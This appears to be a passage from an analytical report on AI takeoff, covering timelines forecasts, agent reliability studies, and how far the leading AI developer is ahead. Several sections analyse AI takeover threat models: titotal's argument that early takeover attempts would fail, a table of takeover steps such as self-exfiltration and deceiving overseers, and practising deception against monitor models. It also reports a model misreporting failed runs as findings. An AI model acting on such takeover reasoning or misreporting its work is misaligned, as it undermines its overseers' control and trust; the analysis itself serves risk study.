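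Algorithmic progress did not clearly accelerate in any of seven public records. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI set a record for training a small image-recognition model, but the gain was not unusually large.

This last finding matters most for takeoff, because better algorithms would feed back into AI research. One explanation is secrecy, since AI companies have good reason to hide methods that make their models cheaper to train. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with building advanced language models. But nobody has much reason to hide a better chess program or a faster way to multiply matrices. More likely, people spent less on AI searches for those than in security, or AI is worse at this kind of problem. The public record is a reason to doubt that AI improves every algorithm it works on, but it cannot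 rule out faster progress inside AI companies.

### What forecasters mean by human-level AI

Forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

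In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected it in 2047. Both groups answered on the assumption that it will happen this century, so their dates would be later without that condition.

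The word "every" pushes the date much later. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and AI has a 95 per cent chance of mastering each one by 2035. If the chances were independent, AI would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of mastering them all. Progress in one occupation usually helps in others, so the true figure would be much higher, but the date would still depend on the slowest occupation. Legg and the two panels could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give dates two decades apart.

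Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question can shift estimated dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also show that the dates are unstable. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, and the median date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier.

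Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. In a February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027. These milestones are similar, and new evidence from Anthropic explains part of the difference between the dates. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with the same definition and information still often disagree widely.

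Earlier, narrower milestones matter more for takeoff, because AI that automates AI research could start an intelligence explosion long before AI could outperform the best lawyers or therapists. A forecast that AI won't be able to do every occupation until 2050 is compatible with a takeoff that begins much sooner, although many people who give late dates also doubt that takeoff will begin early.

### How the date could affect the speed

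The date of human-level AI could also affect what happens next. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* discusses whether hardware or software will be ready last. If the software is ready first, developers will build human-level AI as soon as they have enough chips, so they will have few to spare and growth will depend largely on making more. If the software comes last, there may be a hardware overhang, meaning that enough chips already exist to run many copies.

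Suppose the stock of AI chips triples every year and the same program could arrive in either 2028 or 2032. If the 2028 chips could run one million copies, the 2032 chips could run 81 million. The later AI would start with far more copies to do research and far more computing power for experiments, so its takeoff could be much faster.

The world's AI chips were already in use in the spring of 2026. Todd noted that the price of renting them had risen by about 30 per cent in four months, after years of usually falling by about 30 per cent a year. But owners could make room for a stronger AI by running it in place of weaker models. He estimated that the world's chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. If a human-level AI needed 100 times as much computing power per worker, the same chips could do the work of about a million people, still far more than the number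 who do AI research.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Early arrival would suggest that few breakthroughs remain, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that the last of a few breakthroughs is likely to be a bigger step than the last of many. Growth in computing power may also slow after 2030, when maintaining the recent pace would cost trillions of dollars. An AI that arrived after that would have more chips available but would gain new ones more slowly.

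The argument from spare chips is sound within its limits, but it does not show that an early takeoff would be safer. If AI reached human level in 2028 and took three years to become superintelligent, people would face superintelligence in 2031. If it reached human level in 2032 and took six months, they would have over a year longer to prepare for superintelligence, but much less time to study human-level AI first.

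## How reliable and how even advanced AI is

The classic argument requires an AI that makes almost no mistakes, but an AI can reach human level and still be unreliable, succeeding at a task one day and failing at it the next. Its ability may also be uneven, so that it is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. Researchers often call this jaggedness.

### Why flawed attempts might come first

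The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, argued in *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* that early AGI would be too faulty to conquer the world. With some points from titotal's later writing added, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Every complex program has bugs and every person has mental flaws, so an AGI will probably have faults too.
2. Developers fix the faults that affect an AI's intended work and leave many others alone. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, which did no harm to his chess.
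3. Nobody trains or tests an AI for world conquest. No dataset teaches it to run a secret global conspiracy, so it will have to guess at some steps and will get some of them wrong.
4. An AI needs far less ability to attempt a takeover than to succeed at one. Many AIs will therefore be able to try before any can win.
5. Some of them will try and fail, and people will respond by watching AI more closely and spending more on safety.

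In support of the third step, titotal argues that extra intelligence cannot always make up for missing information. Nobody could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chat messages, however long they thought about it. An AI would have to experiment to get past such obstacles, which takes time and might expose it.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth is less secure, because an AI that can attack can also wait until it is stronger. Titotal answers that waiting is risky, since a more powerful AI with different goals could appear first.

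### Replies to titotal

Several readers replied that an AI would know its own weaknesses. If it could not do a backflip, it would choose a plan that didn't need one, or get people to train it to do backflips without telling them why. This works for faults the AI knows about, but it has to look for its faults with the same flawed mind. titotal points out that an AI completely certain that the Earth is flat would explain away any evidence against it.

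Others replied that companies debug software quickly. Later versions will follow the first AGI, and one good enough to be useful may have few enough bugs to be dangerous. AI sometimes improves this fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that leading models could barely beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but six months later leading models won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty.

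That improvement came from newer models, and it is less clear how well a single model can improve by practising. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI repeatedly attempts a complex board game, and the results suggested that it struggles to learn from experience. A misaligned AI might therefore depend on its developers to fix its faults, and it could not ask them to make it better at plotting against them.

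Another reply is that the gap between human and superhuman skill may be narrow. In the board game Go, AI took only months to go from beating good players to clearly surpassing the best one. Titotal answered that a Go program can play against itself at machine speed, whereas developers of driverless cars spent far longer than expected on rare events that their data didn't cover. A takeover looks more like driving, since it involves unpredictable people and unfamiliar situations.

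Later developments have weakened the second and third steps of titotal's argument the most. Companies want AI that can plan strategy, persuade customers, find security flaws and manage large organisations, and these skills overlap heavily with those needed to take over the world. The leading models of 2026 are trained across a huge number of fields, and titotal accepted that such an AI would be far more likely to succeed than one built for a single purpose.

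An AI might also win despite its faults. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess program that is much stronger than any person but misjudges fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Stockfish may rate such a position as winning until it searches far enough ahead to find the draw. Its developers have largely left this weakness unfixed because fixing it adds little playing strength. By the same reasoning, an AI that beat people at everything except one kind of puzzle could probably still take over.

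The example shows that an AI doesn't have to be perfect to dominate. But chess players cannot easily force Stockfish into a fortress, and they have to follow the rules. People defending themselves against an AI could look for its weak points, cut off its power or refuse to deal with it.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Small error rates matter a great deal in a long plan if any single error makes the plan fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 95 per cent a step, it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing all 100 steps, it would need to get each one right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

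Most errors are not fatal, though. A programmer who makes a typing mistake sees an error message and corrects it. Suppose the agent notices some of its errors in time to undo them and try the step again, as often as necessary, while any error it misses ruins the plan:

| Errors the agent catches and undoes | Success over 100 steps, at 99% per step | Success over 100 steps, at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
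| None | 37% | 0.6% |
| Half | 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Catching errors can matter more than getting each step right the first time. An agent that fails at one step in twenty but catches 99 per cent of its errors leaves fewer errors uncaught than an agent that fails at one step in a hundred and catches 90 per cent. This is how AI can complete week-long programming tasks while still making frequent mistakes.

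The table assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But an agent that failed because it misunderstood something will probably fail again in the same way, and may not recognise the failure.

### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent

METR's time horizons give some evidence of which kind of failure is more common. In late 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours for a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon at 50 per cent, about 2 hours 42 minutes, and a slightly longer one at 80 per cent, 32 minutes. Which model was ahead depended on how reliable the user needed it to be.

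If Opus 4.5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate, its chance of success would have halved with each extra five hours of task length. It would then have succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR found. Some short tasks must have been unusually hard for it, though it could do some much longer ones. GPT-5 was similarly uneven on tasks near its time horizon, and failed some of them on every attempt.

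Retrying does not help with a task that a model always fails. If a 100-step takeover plan contained one such task, the plan would fail even if the AI rarely made errors on the other 99 steps, unless it could find a way around that one. Researchers cannot use METR's tasks to measure the length of tasks that AI could complete with 99 per cent reliability, because a few faulty tasks or wrong answer keys would greatly change the result.

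### Consistency and self-knowledge

A success rate also doesn't show whether a system fails at the same tasks every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking.

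Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random. They looked at four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts end the same way | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Good with tool failures and new formats, weaker with reworded instructions |
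| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Better on average, but often poor at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often and how badly it breaks rules | Far fewer violations in the newest models |

Accuracy improved greatly over two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. The gain in reliability was moderate in customer service and close to zero on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

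The consistency score measures how consistently an agent gets the same result on a task, even if that result is failure. If *p* is the agent's success rate, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes more useful, but its score falls from 1 to 0. Some of the lack of progress could come from models that have begun to solve hard tasks but don't yet solve them every time.

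The results on predictability matter for whether an AI could judge when to wait. An agent can estimate its average success rate correctly and still be unable to tell which attempts will fail. If it succeeds at 70 out of 100 tasks and states 70 per cent confidence in each, its confidence is correct on average but does not show which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better at estimating their average success rate. But on the assistant tasks, these models had not clearly improved at telling successful attempts from failed ones, and some of the most recent had got worse.

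The agents gave these ratings after they finished the work. An AI planning a takeover would have to judge its chances beforehand, on a task it had never tried. If it could not tell a good plan from a bad one, it might attack too early, as titotal expects. But if it knew its judgement was poor, it might not attack at all, and people would get no warning. Two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, are too few to show which is more likely.

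### Tests on paid work

Epoch AI has used its own staff's work to test how far good benchmark scores predict performance in a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

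In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model can meet a fairly high share of requirements on average and still fail every task, because it must meet all of a task's many requirements to pass. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. With a 65 per cent chance, it would do so about 1 per cent of the time.

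Some of the errors were failures of judgement that would not trigger an error message. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work.

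AI succeeded at none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chose them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop every task that AI masters, AI will always appear to fail at everything in the test. The rise in the top score between October and November is more informative, though a month is short and luck may have played a part.

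The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, shows both low reliability and rapid progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on only 2.5 per cent of projects. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 raised this to 16.1 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

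The remaining weaknesses are also getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason. The leading models also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 points in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

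An AI could make up for a weakness by hiring people or using another model, but each additional helper might make a mistake or report the request.

### Whether errors are random or systematic

For a takeover, it matters whether an AI's errors all push in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate two kinds of failure. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a question every time has a systematic error, or bias. One that picks a different answer on each attempt has a random error, or variance. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that is random:

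Error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

The researchers gave models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The models made more random errors relative to systematic ones on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. The same was true of longer attempts at the same question, which suggests that the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. These longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

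Larger models were not always more coherent. In one family of models, errors on easy questions became more systematic as size increased, while errors on the hardest questions stayed as random or became more random, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, they improved faster at identifying that point than at moving steadily towards it.

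Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would count against the classic argument, in which an AI consistently pursues one goal for years.

The measure is a share, though, so it can rise while a model gets better in every way. Take two invented models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
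|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Large model | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

The large model is twice as incoherent as the small one by this measure, but it makes half as much random error, so it would be better at carrying out a long plan, including a harmful one.

The study also provides little evidence about whether AI will have bad goals. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

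Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, to about 1/32 with 32 answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging requires the model to start afresh each time, which is possible with an exam question but usually not with an action in the real world.

### Unreliable generators and sound checkers

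Despite these weaknesses, AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so the AI can make thousands of mistakes before it produces a valid proof.

The quality of the final result depends on both parts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer, and also some wrong ones. The table gives the chance that an answer it accepts is correct:

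| Answers from the AI that are correct | Checker never accepts a wrong answer | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |

An AI that is right once in a hundred attempts can give completely reliable results if a perfect checker screens its answers, and it takes about 100 attempts on average to get a correct one. If the checker misses one error in ten, most of the answers it accepts are wrong. A model that prefers its own work to better work by people is an unreliable checker.

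Two results from November show how well AI and machine-checkable proofs work together. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Claude Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI's AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

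In the second case, people still had to check whether the definitions described the problem that physicists wanted to solve, because Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Even in mathematics, the checker covers only the part of the work that someone has stated exactly.

### Which steps of a takeover an AI could check

A takeover would mix steps that an AI could test in private with steps that it could test only by taking them:

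| Step | Whether the AI could check its work first |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw in widely used software | Yes, by attacking its own copy of the software |
| Copy itself to outside computers | Partly. It can confirm that the copy runs, but not that nobody noticed |
| Develop a new weapon | Slowly, because it would need physical experiments |
| Deceive the people who oversee it | Hardly at all, since a failed lie could expose it |
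| Overcome all resistance | No, because it would get only one attempt |

The first row fits what happened in 2026, when reports of software flaws rose much faster than most other kinds of discovery. AI is likely to become dangerous in computer security well before it is equally good at the steps in the rows below.

A plan's success would depend largely on the steps that have no checker. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and the AI can check and repeat 90 of them until they are almost certain to work. If it gets each of the other ten right 99 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If its success rate on each of those steps is 90 per cent, the plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and if it is 80 per cent, about 11 per cent. An AI's success at mathematical proofs is therefore poor evidence that it could carry out a takeover, because almost every step in mathematics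 has a checker.

An AI could try to improve its odds on the uncheckable steps by practising deception on copies of the models that monitor it, or by learning from millions of ordinary conversations what persuades people. It could also choose a plan with fewer such steps. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gains power mostly by doing useful work until people depend on it, and it can judge from their approval whether each step has succeeded. Titotal considers slowly accumulating wealth and influence far more plausible than a sudden attack with new technology, but still expects an early AGI to fail because it would have to deal with so many unpredictable people.

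Unreliability makes failed takeover attempts more likely, but it could also make them harder to recognise. If AI systems often delete files, ignore instructions or misreport their results by accident, an engineer who catches one doing so on purpose may assume it is another bug.

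## How far ahead the leading developer is

An AI with serious faults could still take control if every other AI were much weaker, so the risk depends partly on how far ahead the leading AI is. In late 2026 no company had a clear lead among public models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied in September on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026), although GPT-6 Astra cost about 40 per cent as much per task. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

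Open-weight and Chinese models are further behind, but estimates of the distance vary with the method.

### Months between equal scores

Epoch measures a follower's lag as the time since the world's best model reached the follower's current score. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

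Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on its capabilities index for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that the open-weight model was four months behind on average. This method counts a follower as caught up unless the older model is significantly better. If the follower has to score higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap in scores was eight points. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points is about seven months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

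Epoch AI also compared Chinese models with American ones, and its *Open-weight models* includes an estimate of the lag in computer security skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a similar estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Followers | What the tests cover | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
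| Open-weight models | Computer security (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight models | Computer security (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models | General ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These figures may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and open-weight developers seem to do this more than others. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

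Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, restarted the argument in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 counted Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks and found that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with a remark ten weeks earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But his remark covered a narrower set of skills than most of those benchmarks test, and Epoch's October estimate for computer security is still within his range.

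The gap between developers can also vary widely around its average. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap repeatedly widens when one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then narrows as the others work out how it did so. A lead could therefore be unusually large just after a breakthrough, when it would matter most.

All these estimates are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then Claude Fable 5 was nine points further ahead on the same index, and GLM's developers might need much more than 3.4 months to match it. The backward-looking lag equals the time a follower needs to catch up only if both developers progress at the same steady pace.

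### Dates of equal achievements

Another way to measure the lead is to compare when two companies achieve the same thing. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This problem, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, had been open since the late 1970s.

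The shared date shows that both companies had solved the problem by late November, but not necessarily at the same time. Either could have had its proof for weeks, and OpenAI may have published when it did because Anthropic had just done so. The companies may also have put very different amounts of effort into the problem. The 2025 mathematical olympiad was a fairer comparison because the contest fixed both the questions and the date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same number of problems there.

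AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its tests began. Both models date from April 2026, which is evidence against assuming that a sudden advance must leave one developer alone in the lead.

### Shares of computing power

Computing power is a guide to what a developer can do next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading American laboratories were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

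| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

No laboratory was far ahead, and even OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of the computing power they used. During a fast takeoff, a company that owns its chips could take them back from customers, whereas one that rents depends on its suppliers.

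These totals also combine research with serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its budget on research and training, so the companies were probably closer in research than the table suggests. Anthropic's total is also less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate relies mainly on a leaked memo to OpenAI's investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 suggests a lower share, about 42 per cent.

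The gap between countries is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. By the end of 2025, smugglers may have supplied a third of China's total, or about 660,000 H100 equivalents. China would then have about two million in all, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026, roughly the world record two years earlier. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. If the world record keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will then have about 2 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

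Chip supply limits China more than data center construction does. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site that could in principle draw about six times as much power as Horinger, but points out that China can build such a data center much faster than it can make enough chips to fill it.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which national totals miss. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, these rentals were not capped, and their total is unknown. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese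 AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement, and in December it was too early to see any change in the models.

### Unreleased models

Public scores leave out models that developers withhold for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. METR was able to include some of these models in the analysis that found Anthropic's progress had sped up. Mowshowitz notes that adding the most recent ones raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 times its old rate to about 1.9 times.

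Two companies' public models can therefore be equally good even when one company is ahead. Suppose one company releases its best model as soon as it is ready, while another has had an equally good model for four months before releasing it. The second company is four months ahead. If its research is running at twice its earlier pace, it will have made as much progress in those four months as it used to make in eight.

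Developers behind the leader also have unreleased models. Alibaba, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. If other companies do the same, the lag of open-weight models will become a worse measure of how far behind their developers are.

### What narrows a lead

A follower can copy methods without repeating all the research behind them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training computation. Just knowing that a method works helps rivals decide where to put their effort.

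Followers need time to copy a leader's new method. Even a laboratory that understood the method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and models.

Researchers carry knowledge when they change jobs, but this does not always help developers that are behind. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Richer companies can therefore hire people away from poorer ones.

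Stealing a model's parameters could close a gap much faster, as it does in *AI 2027*. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, and would not necessarily learn how to train the next model.

### How much distillation matters

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

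In experiments, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) works well, but smaller models retain less of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest. Of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. About four billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

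Estimating how much computing power distillation saves is much harder. On one mathematics benchmark the saving was more than a hundredfold, but on a set of science questions it was only severalfold. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models on several benchmarks with one-sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training, so other parts may explain some of the gain. From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a follower with one-tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had two-fifths.

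Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit. Epoch's evidence fits the second account better, partly because reasoning models also need to learn from their own trial and error, which takes chips and practice tasks.

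Distillation is also limited by access. A developer can learn only from models it can use, so it cannot overtake the leader by distillation alone, and it falls further behind if the leader keeps its best models private.

### What widens a lead

Secrecy widens a lead by denying rivals both published methods and model outputs to train on. Computing power has a more lasting effect. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Laboratories use most of their research computing power for experiments, so a laboratory with less of it can test fewer ideas and is also limited to training smaller models. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several, but a laboratory with more computing power keeps its full advantage if it adopts the same methods.

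AI that helps with research could widen the gap even if each company's share of chips stayed the same, because the company with the best AI and the most chips can run more and better automated researchers than its rivals. Epoch judged in April 2026 that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

### A three-month lead when the pace doubles

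Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and AI then doubles the pace of its research while its rival continues at the old pace. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from 3 months to 15. A 15-month lead would be about 17 points on Epoch's index, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

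Now suppose the rival also doubles its pace, but three months after the leader. In those three months the lead grows from three to six months of progress at the old pace, and then it stops growing. At its new pace the rival can cover six months of progress in three, so it is still three months behind on the calendar. We would expect this if AI starts to speed up research at a certain level of ability, because the rival reaches that level three months after the leader.

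A rival with fewer chips might gain less from equally good AI. The table includes one that reaches only 1.5 times the old pace, and shows where each rival stands after a year:

| Rival's pace | Leader's advantage in old-pace progress | How long ago the leader was at the rival's level | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 15 months | 7.5 months | 15 months |
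| 1.5 times as fast from month 3 | 10.5 months | about 5 months | 7 months |
| Twice as fast from month 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Epoch's method gives the backward-looking figure in the third column. For the rival that never speeds up, that figure is 7.5 months, although catching up would take 15. Published estimates therefore understate a lead most when the leader is pulling away.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives a rough check on whether faster progress is giving one developer a growing lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled since October 2025. Just before then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about three points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a lag of two or three months. If Anthropic had then moved at twice OpenAI's pace for a year, it would have been nine or ten months ahead by late 2026, but the two companies' best public models were roughly level. OpenAI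 may have sped up too, or Anthropic's old pace may have been slower than OpenAI's. Anthropic may also have a lead in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot measure.

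## Whether a lead becomes dominance

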